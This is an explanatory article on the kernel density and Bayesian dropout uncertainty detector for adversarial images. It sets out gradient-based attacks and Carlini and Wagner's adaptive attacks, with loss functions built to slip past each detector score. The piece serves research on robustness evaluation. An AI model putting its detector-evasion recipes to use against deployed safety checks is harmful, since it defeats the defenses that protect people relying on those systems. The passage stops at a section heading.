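# The Kernel Density and Bayesian Uncertainty Detector for Adversarial Examples (Feinman et al., 2017)

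## Adversarial examples and how a detector is tested

The kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty detector is a test for images that someone has altered to fool a neural network. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed it in March of that year in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. The detector gives each image two scores. The density score measures how close the image's features (the activations of the network's last hidden layer) are to those of training images from the class the network predicts. The dropout uncertainty measures how much the network's output varies over repeated runs with random units switched off. A logistic regression then uses both scores to classify the image as adversarial or not. The detector did well against the attacks in the original paper, but none of them took the detector into account. Two months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial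 Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, published attacks that were designed to evade each score and succeeded.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. People often do not notice the change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose. Adversarial examples also transfer, which means that an image built to fool one network will often fool another with a different design or different training data.

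Distortion is the size of the change to an image, measured by default as the L2 (Euclidean) distance between the original and adversarial images. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, turning four pixels from black to white gives a distortion of 2. Some attacks use other distances, such as L0, the number of pixels changed, or L∞, the largest change to any one pixel.

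Researchers first tried to make networks classify these images correctly, with little success. One promising defense, defensive distillation, trained a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016) then introduced stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that defeated it every time. No defense against those attacks was available when Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) argued for detection in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. A partly autonomous system that flags a manipulated input can stop and ask a human to take over. A detector also leaves the classifier unchanged, and its task looks easier because it doesn't have to find the right label.

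Detecting adversarial examples is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. Suppose a classifier with a detector attached accepts a natural image x and labels it correctly, and either flags or correctly labels every version of x within distance ε. Given an altered image within ε/2 of x, a new classifier can keep the original classifier's label if the detector accepts the image. If not, it searches everything within ε/2 of the altered image for a point the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. At least one such point exists, because x itself is in range, and every such point is within ε of x, so its label is correct. The new classifier therefore resists all attacks up to ε/2. The search would take far too long on a real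 network for this to work as a defense, but the proof is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Researchers still propose new detectors, including *USAD* (2026).

### The attacks

Feinman and colleagues tested their detector on four attacks, one in two versions. All four use the network's gradients, which describe how a small change to each pixel affects the output.

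The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J is the cost that training is meant to reduce, for an image x with true label y. The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the cost. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that this crude step works because, if a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, the step shifts its total by εmn. That shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. With ε at 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

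Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this step many times at a smaller size, clipping the pixels after each step so that none differs from its original value by more than ε. Feinman and colleagues used two versions. BIM-A stops at the first misclassification, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. BIM-B continues well past the boundary. In their released code, *detecting adversarial samples*, the attack always runs for 50 steps, and BIM-A keeps the first misclassified image while BIM-B keeps the last image.

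The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a large amount. It works out how each pixel affects the score of every class, picks the pair of pixels that would do most to raise the target class's score and lower the others, changes that pair, and repeats until the model predicts the target class. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reached a 97% success rate on handwritten digits while changing about 4% of the pixels.

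The table gives the average distortion of each attack in Feinman and colleagues' tests, and the accuracy that the network had left. MNIST is a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 a set of 60,000 small color images of ten kinds of object. (They also used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.)

| Attack | MNIST distortion | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
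|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.22 | 5.87% | 2.74 | 7.03% |
| BIM-A | 2.62 | 0.00% | 0.48 | 0.57% |
| BIM-B | 5.37 | 0.00% | 2.14 | 0.57% |
| JSMA | 5.00 | 2.70% | 3.45 | 0.20% |
| C&W | 4.71 | 0.79% | 2.70 | 0.89% |

FGSM distorts MNIST images more than twice as much as BIM-A does, yet it fools the network less often. It was designed for speed, and a detector that catches its examples is detecting a fairly crude change.

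The last row is the C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in their 2016 paper. It treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · loss(x′)

loss(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)_t, −κ )

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one, so the first term is the squared distortion. Z(x′) stands for the logits, the network's raw class scores, and t for the target label. The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives a positive number when another class leads and a negative number when the target leads. The loss stops falling once the target's lead reaches the constant κ (kappa). For example, if the target's logit is 9 and the runner-up's is 7, the difference is −2. With κ = 0, the loss is already at its minimum of 0, and the attack can focus on reducing the distortion.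 With κ = 5, the loss is −2 and can still fall to −5, so the attack continues to increase the lead and produces an image that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too large, the attack ignores distortion. Carlini and Wagner find a suitable value by binary search, and they use logits in the loss so that such a value exists. Softmax outputs, the probabilities that the network computes from the logits, are nearly flat around a natural image because the network already gives one class a probability close to 1. For one loss based on softmax outputs, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the natural image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start changing the image is then far too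 large as the image nears the adversarial example. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c works throughout.

A badly chosen loss can make a weak defense look strong. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, attacks using the logit loss (with κ = 0) succeeded every time. With softmax outputs in place of logits, the same formula succeeded between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a smaller drop on CIFAR-10, from 100% to 89% for one network and 93% for another.

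Feinman and colleagues used the L0 variant of the C&W attack, which keeps the number of changed pixels low, whereas Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study used the L2 variant, a difference that matters when comparing their results. The average L2 distortion on MNIST was 4.71 in Feinman and colleagues' tests and 2.05 in Carlini and Wagner's, though the networks were different. The detector's released code has only a placeholder for the C&W attack, so it can't be used to rerun that part of the original tests.

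### The off-manifold premise

The detector assumes that adversarial examples lie outside the region that natural images occupy. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and nearly all of that space is meaningless static. Many researchers assume that natural images occupy only a thin region of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, which contains a submanifold for each class. Moving along the manifold can turn an image of one thing into an image of another, which changes the true label. Because an adversarial change keeps the true label the same, Feinman and colleagues conclude that it must push the image off the manifold. This is more an intuition than a derivation, and they present it as an assumption.

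They then distinguish three cases by where the altered image ends up relative to the class that the network now predicts:

1. The image is far from the submanifold of the predicted class. The density score is for this case, since few training images of that class will have similar features.
2. The image is near that submanifold but far from the decision boundary.
3. The image is near both.

Feinman and colleagues added dropout uncertainty because distance from the submanifold reveals little when an image is close to it. Dropout uncertainty should work best near the decision boundary, where a small disturbance to the network can flip the label. They concede that an image near the wrong class and far from the boundary presents "significant difficulty for detection". BIM-A and BIM-B roughly test this reasoning, because BIM-A leaves images at the boundary and BIM-B moves them far beyond it.

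The premise that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold seems to hold for ordinary attacks. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites several papers that found this. One of them, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), also used generative models to approximate the manifold and found adversarial examples on it. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes a cleaner test on artificial data whose manifold is a sphere. The attack puts the point back on the sphere after every step, so any error it finds is on the manifold. In the experiments of *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks that stayed approximately on the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it.

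*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out that it is very hard to tell whether a real photograph is on or off the manifold, and that defenses built on the premise that adversarial examples lie off it have a poor record. Leaving the manifold may be a by-product of particular attacks. If so, an attacker who knows what the detector measures can look for adversarial examples that stay close to the manifold.

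### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold chosen by the operator. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other inputs that it flags. A more sensitive threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random non-adversarial one. Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

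Feinman and colleagues report their main results as ROC-AUC. Their non-adversarial inputs were natural images and copies of those images with random noise about as large as the attacks' perturbations. The noisy copies are a sensible control because a detector that reacts to any disturbance would flag them too.

A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still be impractical, because attacks are rare in most uses. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 inputs, it flags on average 0.9 adversarial ones and 99.9 natural ones, or about 111 false alarms for each attack caught. If the false positive rate were 1% and the detection rate stayed the same, there would be about 11. Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

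Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study tested ten detectors, drawn from the first seven papers to propose them, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both against three kinds of attacker. One, the zero-knowledge attacker, does not know there is a detector and runs the C&W attack on the classifier alone. Any useful detector should catch this attack. Another, the perfect-knowledge attacker, knows the detector and all its parameters. For this case, Carlini and Wagner gave each defense its own new loss, which is low only when an image fools both the classifier and the detector. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense it must evade is called an adaptive attack.

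The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training procedure but does not have its parameters or training data. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the adversarial examples transferring to the original. This attack is worth testing only when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner recorded how often attacks succeeded and how much distortion each successful attack needed. Distortion matters because a defense that forces an attacker to make visible changes has some value even if it can be beaten. Carlini and Wagner counted the density score and the dropout uncertainty as two of the ten detectors and attacked them separately, but did not test the logistic regression that combines them.

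## Kernel density among training images of the predicted class

If someone alters a handwritten 3 so that the network classifies it as an 8, the density score measures how similar the image is to the 8s in the training set. Feinman and colleagues expected the altered image to be an unusual 8, because the attack only had to push it across the decision boundary, not make it resemble any real 8.

### Computing the score

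The detector runs the image x through the network and keeps the predicted class t and the features φ(x), which are a list of numbers. It then measures the Euclidean distance from φ(x) to the features of every training image x_i of class t. Each distance becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of these numbers:

density(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ² )

Here n is the number of training images of class t, and the sum runs over those images. The bandwidth σ sets how fast a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. A training image with identical features contributes 1, one at distance σ contributes 0.37, and one at distance 3σ contributes about 0.0001. The detector flags x if the average is below a threshold. (Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign. That must be a misprint, since the score would then grow with distance.)

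Suppose σ is 1 and the predicted class has only three training images. A natural image whose features lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from theirs gets contributions of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, so its density is about 0.39. An altered image at distances 2, 2.5 and 3 gets a density of about 0.007. Its distances are roughly twice as large on average, but its density is more than 50 times lower. About 90% of the altered image's density comes from the nearest training image.

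Feinman and colleagues compare features rather than pixels because pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. A photograph of a truck and a copy shifted by a few pixels can be far apart in pixel space. The deeper layers of a network tend to remove such differences, and Feinman and colleagues expected each class to form a simpler, flatter region there than in pixel space. There are also fewer features than pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while the network in the released code has 512 features. For MNIST, the numbers are 784 and 128.

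One drawback of using features is that they come from the same network the attacker is trying to fool. The network computes its logits from the features in a single linear step, so an attack that changes the predicted label must move the features into the region where the new label's logit is highest. Most training images of that class also lie in this region, so the density score can only help if the attack stops in a part of it that those images don't occupy.

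### The bandwidth

The score depends heavily on the bandwidth σ. With σ at 0.2, the natural image in the example would have a density of about 0.0006, nearly all of it from one training image. At a bandwidth this small, the estimate has a peak at each training image and gaps in between, and a natural image that falls into a gap looks adversarial. With σ at 10, the natural image would score 0.98 and the altered one 0.94, so the detector could hardly separate them. A larger training set allows a smaller bandwidth because it leaves fewer gaps.

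Feinman and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the bandwidth that gave the highest likelihood to training images left out of the density estimate. If those images were included, the smallest bandwidth would always have the highest likelihood, because every training image is at distance 0 from itself. The released code sets the bandwidth to 1.20 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for SVHN. The code's software library divides by 2σ², whereas the formula above divides by σ², so these values correspond to about 1.70, 0.37 and 1.41 in the formula. They suit only the networks in the paper, and the code includes a warning to tune the bandwidth again if the network changes.

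Even a well-tuned density relies on plain Euclidean distance, which treats every direction alike even if the features of a class vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) criticize the score for this in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The density also ignores how the neighbors are arranged. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a normal point and an adversarial one that both have a density of 0.92, although the points around them spread out in different ways.

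### Density in the original tests

Feinman and colleagues first followed a few MNIST images through the basic iterative method. At each step, they computed the density for the original class and for the class the network predicted at the end. The original-class density fell and the final-class density rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. The researchers interpreted this as the images moving toward the wrong class's manifold without reaching it.

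They then measured how often an adversarial image had a lower density than the original image, and how often it had a lower density than the noisy copy of the original. Each image's density was computed among training images of its own predicted class. If the attacks had no effect on density, both figures would be around 50%.

| Attack | MNIST, below original | MNIST, below noisy copy | CIFAR-10, below original | CIFAR-10, below noisy copy |
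|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 90.0% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| BIM-A | 98.0% | 98.7% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| BIM-B | 90.5% | 86.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| JSMA | 98.5% | 96.5% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| C&W | 98.4% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |

The noisy copies give similar results to the originals, which suggests that not just any disturbance lowers the density. The effect is weaker on CIFAR-10 for FGSM and BIM-A. BIM-B, which pushes images far past the decision boundary, lowers the density less often than BIM-A on MNIST but much more often on CIFAR-10. The reason is unclear, and Feinman and colleagues don't offer one.

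These percentages come from comparing each altered image with its own original, which a detector doesn't have, so they are not detection rates. A detector has to apply one threshold to all images. An attack might lower an image's density from 0.39 to 0.2, and the altered image would still score higher than many unusual natural images.

### Evading the score

Carlini and Wagner first used the ordinary C&W attack, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and this was enough to evade it on CIFAR-10. For 80% of test images, the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the original. A detector that looks for low densities would therefore tend to flag the original before the adversarial example.

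On MNIST the density score did catch the ordinary attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a term that penalizes low density:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( loss(x′) + penalty(x′) )

penalty(x′) = max( −log density(x′) − ε, 0 )

Here ε is the median of −log density over the training images and is unrelated to the pixel limit ε in FGSM. The penalty reaches 0 once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. To flag such an image, the operator would need a threshold that also flags about half of all natural images.

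In the example above, suppose the natural image's density of 0.39 is also the median for the training images. Then ε is about 0.95. The altered image's density of 0.007 gives a −log density of 4.99, so its penalty is 4.99 − 0.95, or about 4.0. If the attack moves the features to distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the density rises to 0.16 and the penalty falls to 0.86. When the density reaches 0.39, the penalty is 0, and raising the density further does not change it.

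The attack uses the logarithm of the density because the raw density would give it almost no slope to follow at the start. Densities of 0.0007 and 0.007 differ by only about 0.006, but their logarithms differ by 2.3. The logarithm keeps the loss on an even scale, as logits do in the base attack.

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two phases. They first solved the ordinary C&W problem to get an image that fooled the classifier, which the detector would typically still flag. They then started from that image and minimized the new objective with the penalty. Having two phases let them use a different c in each. To save time, they computed the density from a random sample of 100 training images.

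The attack produced MNIST images that the density score did not detect, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, an increase of 86%. People begin to notice the changes at that level, so the detector does make an attack on MNIST harder. Still, four of the five attacks in Feinman and colleagues' own MNIST tests had a higher average distortion than 3.81, though on a different network. The attack also aimed for a higher density than it needed. In the first version of their study, Carlini and Wagner say they wanted detection to be no better than chance even if the defender accepted a false positive rate of 50%, while a real defender would probably need a rate well below 1%. Against a realistic threshold, the attacker could stop at a lower density, probably with less distortion.

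Keeping the training data secret doesn't help much. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%. The attacker built a separate density estimate from that 5%, and the attack succeeded with the same distortion. This makes sense because the score is an average over a class, which can be estimated from a modest sample. However, the attacker still had full access to the classifier, and therefore to the features.

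Researchers still test new detectors this way. The adaptive attack in *USAD* maximizes the classification loss minus the detector's statistic. It fixes the maximum change to each pixel in advance, whereas Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest distortion that works.

Carlini and Wagner believe the density score does better on MNIST because it is effectively a nearest-neighbor classifier on the network's features. Such a classifier labels an image by the training images closest to it. Similarly, the density score is high only if training images of the predicted class are close by, and in the worked example one close neighbor supplied most of the density. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work in which a similar method, a support vector machine with the same kind of kernel, protected MNIST well. Their explanation is reasonable for MNIST, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't explain why an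 ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 would raise the density.

### The conflict on CIFAR-10

Feinman and colleagues found that the C&W attack lowered density in 92.4% of cases on CIFAR-10, whereas Carlini and Wagner found that it raised density in 80%. Their tests differed in several ways.

| | Feinman and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| C&W variant | L0 | L2 |
| Network | 12-layer convolutional network | 32-layer ResNet |
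| Accuracy on natural images | 82.6% | 91.5% |
| Mean distortion of the attack | 2.70 | 0.169 |

(A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers.) The L0 variant can change individual pixels drastically, and its images were about 16 times as far from the originals as the L2 attack's images. One might suspect that these large changes produced strange features and that the smaller L2 changes did not.

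A later experiment makes this explanation doubtful. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and attacked it with the L2 variant. The distortion was 0.65, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. This converts to an L2 distance of about 0.14, close to Carlini and Wagner's 0.169. The density score still separated adversarial from natural images with an ROC-AUC of 95.3%.

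That figure is incompatible with a rise in density for 80% of the images. In the best case for the detector, the remaining 20% would end up with the lowest densities of all, and the 80% that rose would have started as the least dense and risen only slightly. A random natural image would then always have a higher density than an altered image from the 20%, and would have a higher density than one from the 80% about 60% of the time. The ROC-AUC would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. Pang and colleagues reported a higher score, 75.4%, even with a high-confidence attack (κ = 10).

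So the L2 attack and the ResNet are not enough to explain Carlini and Wagner's result. The bandwidth may matter. Pang and colleagues set σ² to about 3.8, and Carlini and Wagner don't give a value in their account of the test. The target labels and training details could matter too. No study seems to have changed these factors one at a time, and the cause remains unknown.

The disagreement matters less for security, because an attacker can evade the density score on CIFAR-10 with changes too small for people to see, whether or not the attack needs the penalty. When Pang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack on the same ordinary ResNet, every CIFAR-10 image reached the required density. The average distortion was about 0.27, roughly double that of the ordinary attack.

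### Retraining the network to sharpen the score

Pang and colleagues' main proposal was to keep the density score and change how the network learns its features. Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Their alternative is reverse cross-entropy:

reverse cross-entropy(x, y) = −(1/(L − 1)) · Σ log F(x)_i, over all classes i ≠ y

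F(x)_i is the probability of class i, y is the true class and L is the number of classes. The loss is smallest when the true class has probability 0 and the other classes have equal probabilities, such as 1/9 each when there are ten classes. This trains a network to give the true class the lowest score. Reversing the sign of every logit then turns the network into an ordinary classifier, which gives the true class the highest score and the wrong classes nearly equal scores.

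The tie among the wrong classes should help the detector because it confines the features of natural images to a thin region for each class, which gives an attacker a smaller region to reach. Pang and colleagues also used a smaller bandwidth for the retrained network, with σ² a tenth as large. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on natural images, and the CIFAR-10 error rate was 7.02%, compared with 7.13% for ordinary training. The density score's ROC-AUC against the high-confidence C&W attack rose from 75.4% to 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.1% to 99.6% on MNIST.

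They then ran the adaptive attack with κ set to 0. The table shows the share of images for which the attack failed to bring the penalty to 0, meaning their density stayed below the training median. It also shows the average distortion, converted to L2 distance.

| Training | MNIST, attack failed | MNIST distortion | CIFAR-10, attack failed | CIFAR-10 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1% | 1.88 | 0% | 0.27 |
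| Reverse cross-entropy | 77% | 3.47 | 12% | 0.85 |

Retraining roughly doubled the distortion on MNIST and tripled it on CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues report that the changes became visible. But the attack still succeeded on 88% of the CIFAR-10 images. A working detector would also catch fewer images than the failure rates suggest, because an image just below the median density would pass any threshold with a reasonable false positive rate.

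There is also reason to doubt the 77% on MNIST. The attack has no upper limit on distortion, so it could in principle turn any image into a training image of the target class with above-average density, which would bring the penalty to 0. A failure therefore means that the search got stuck, and a better search might succeed. Pang and colleagues tried to fool the density score and the network's confidence together, with κ at 5, and failed on every image, even with the ordinary network. But many training images have both high confidence and high density, so the two conditions are compatible, and the total failure looks more like a problem with the attack than a strength of the detector.

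The retrained network also did well when the attacker had no access to it. Pang and colleagues built adversarial examples on a 32-layer ResNet and tried them on a 56-layer one. Fewer than half fooled the second network on MNIST, and fewer than 15% did on CIFAR-10. This was a fairly easy test, since κ was 0 and images that barely cross one network's decision boundary often fail to cross another's. Carlini and Wagner attacked a different detector on MNIST and raised the transfer rate from 84% to 98% by using high-confidence examples.

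No later attack on the retrained network seems to have appeared. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats Pang and colleagues' results and mentions no such attack, so the only evidence that retraining withstands an adaptive attack still comes from the researchers who proposed it.

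## Variation in the network's answer under dropout

Feinman and colleagues added dropout uncertainty because the density score can't detect an altered image whose features resemble those of real training images. As dropout switches off different units, the network's answer should change little for a natural image and more for an adversarial example.

### Dropout as approximate inference

Dropout was introduced as a training method to reduce overfitting. At each training step, every unit in a chosen layer outputs 0 with a fixed probability, often one half, which keeps the network from depending too much on any one unit. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Feinman and colleagues left it on. Their MNIST network drops half of the units in two places, after the last pooling layer and after the fully connected layer that follows it. Their CIFAR-10 network drops half of the units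 in three places. In both networks, dropout comes only after the convolutional layers, so those layers give the same output each time the same input is run.

In 2015, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave a theoretical reason to treat this variation as a measure of uncertainty. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, which favors weights that fit the training data. Predictions from different sets of weights drawn from the posterior should agree near the training data, because all the likely weights fit that data, but they can differ elsewhere.

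The exact posterior over a deep network's weights is intractable, so variational inference approximates it with the closest distribution from a simpler family. For dropout, each distribution in the family generates sets of weights with random units switched off. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximately finds the closest one. Each run with dropout on therefore uses weights drawn from an approximate posterior, and the spread of the outputs across runs estimates the model's uncertainty.

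Feinman and colleagues use a Gaussian process to illustrate what uncertainty could add to the density score. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a distribution over functions instead of weights. In their one-dimensional example, two test points are equally far from their nearest training points, but the model is much less certain about one of them.

### Computing the uncertainty

The detector runs the image T = 50 times with dropout on. Run i gives a list of softmax outputs y_i, one for each class, and ȳ is the average of these lists. The uncertainty is:

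U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖y_i‖² − ‖ȳ‖²

Here ‖y‖² is the sum of the squared outputs, so the formula splits into one part for each class. Each part is the mean of that class's squared outputs minus the square of its mean output, which is the variance. U(x) is therefore the sum of these variances, and it is 0 if every run gives the same result. Feinman and colleagues average the variances instead of adding them, which only changes the scale. Carlini and Wagner used the sum with 30 runs and found that the number of runs mattered little above 20.

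Suppose there are two classes and four runs. For a natural image, the first class gets outputs of 0.98, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.97, which have a variance of 0.00005. The two outputs in each run add up to 1, so the second class has the same variance, and the uncertainty is the sum of the two, 0.0001. For an altered image, the first class gets 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Each class then has a variance of 0.075, and the uncertainty is 0.15. Carlini and Wagner flag images with an uncertainty above 0.02, so they would accept the first image and flag the second.

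An attacker can keep the uncertainty below the threshold of 0.02 by raising the average output for the wrong class to 99%. Softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1, so ‖y_i‖² is never more than 1. If one class has an average output of p, ‖ȳ‖² is at least p², so the uncertainty can't exceed 1 − p², which is 0.0199 at p = 0.99.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) connects the variance, a fairly ad hoc measure, to mutual information, a more principled one. Mutual information is based on entropy, which measures how evenly an output spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy is high for a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, even if every run splits the probability between them in the same way. Mutual information is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs, so it is high only when the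 outputs differ between runs. Smith and Gal expand the logarithms in this expression as a series, and the leading term is the summed variance. In the example above, the mutual information is 0.17 for the altered image and 0.0009 for the natural one, compared with variances of 0.15 and 0.0001.

Mutual information has the same weakness as the variance, since it can't exceed the entropy of the average output. Smith and Gal point out that an attack lowers this entropy as a side effect when it makes the wrong class more probable.

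### Uncertainty in the original tests

Feinman and colleagues made the same comparisons for uncertainty as for density. The table shows how often the adversarial image had the higher uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST, above original | MNIST, above noisy copy | CIFAR-10, above original | CIFAR-10, above noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
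| BIM-B | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

The results resemble those for density, except for BIM-B. On CIFAR-10, BIM-B raised the uncertainty of only 4.0% of the images, so a detector that relies on high uncertainty would usually flag the original before the altered version. BIM-A, the same attack stopped at the first misclassification, raised the uncertainty of 83.4%. The difference therefore comes from how far the attack moves the images, not the direction. They look uncertain near the decision boundary and certain once the attack has pushed them well past it.

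The softmax function helps to explain this. Suppose that switching off some units reduces the predicted class's lead over its only rival by 4 logits. If the lead was 1, that class's output falls from 0.73 to 0.05. If the lead was 10, it falls only from 0.99995 to 0.998, which adds very little variance. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar pattern, in which dropout uncertainty tracks attack strength only in a low-confidence window, where the prediction is starting to change.

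Feinman and colleagues conclude from the table that adversarial examples generally have higher uncertainty, and they don't discuss the exception, BIM-B. The exception was already a serious warning, because BIM-B made images look certain just by running for longer, even though it wasn't designed to evade any detector.

### Evading the score

Carlini and Wagner first confirmed that the score detects weak attacks. On MNIST, with the threshold at 0.02, it detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples at a false positive rate below 1%. It was also fairly effective against the unmodified C&W attack, detecting 75% of the examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where the density score had failed.

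Their first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class. They gave it this logit:

extra logit = (1 + U(x) − τ) · max Z(x)_i

Here τ is the detection threshold. If the uncertainty is above τ, the extra logit is larger than all the others, and the combined system classifies the image as adversarial. If the uncertainty is below τ, the system assigns the image to one of the ordinary classes. An attacker can then run the C&W attack on the combined system as if it were a single classifier, and any image that it assigns to the target class also passes the detector. The same construction had defeated other detectors in their study, but this detector still caught 60% of the examples.

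The attack failed because its loss was hard to optimize. The uncertainty is computed from softmax outputs rather than logits, so no single value of c works throughout the search. Softmax losses in the base attack have the same problem. A defender who stopped after this test might have concluded that the score was fairly robust.

The second adaptive attack left the uncertainty out of the loss altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew K random sets of units to switch off and kept them fixed, which gave K ordinary networks without any randomness. They then added up the C&W loss over these networks:

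minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ loss_j(x′), over the K networks

Each loss uses logits, so the search works well. If the image fools all K networks and K is large enough, dropping a new random set of units will probably give the same wrong label. Agreement on the label doesn't guarantee low uncertainty, since two runs with outputs of 0.6 and 0.99 agree on the label but have an uncertainty of 0.076. A positive κ helps because it makes every network score the target class clearly above the others.

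This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the mean distortion rose 80%, from 2.05 to 3.68, and the changes were almost visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 1.1, and people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner call the CIFAR-10 increase fivefold, although 1.1 is 6.5 times the 0.169 they give for the unprotected ResNet. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by about 2% of its range, while 3.68 on MNIST changes each by about 13%.

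(These figures come from the November 2017 version of the study. In the May version, Carlini and Wagner give an increase of only 95% on CIFAR-10.)

The attack also works without access to the defender's network. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different parts of the MNIST training set and built adversarial examples on one of them, and 90% of these examples also fooled the other network. Raising the distortion by another 15%, to 4.23, increased this share to 98%.

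Carlini and Wagner see the small increase in distortion as a success for the defense. Dropout makes the attacker fool many versions of a network at once, which is nearly as hard as fooling a network that the attacker can't inspect. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since adversarial examples that transfer between networks need about four times the usual distortion on that dataset. They call dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten defenses that was "not completely broken", and randomization the most promising direction for future work.

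That verdict is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but less so for MNIST. Carlini and Wagner say that 3.68 was the largest distortion needed to defeat any of the defenses on MNIST, but they report 3.81 for the density score. On CIFAR-10, a fivefold increase in distortion is of limited use if the altered image still looks like the original. Nevertheless, the 2019 paper *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* cites the verdict as a reason to study detection based on uncertainty.

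### Would better Bayesian inference help?

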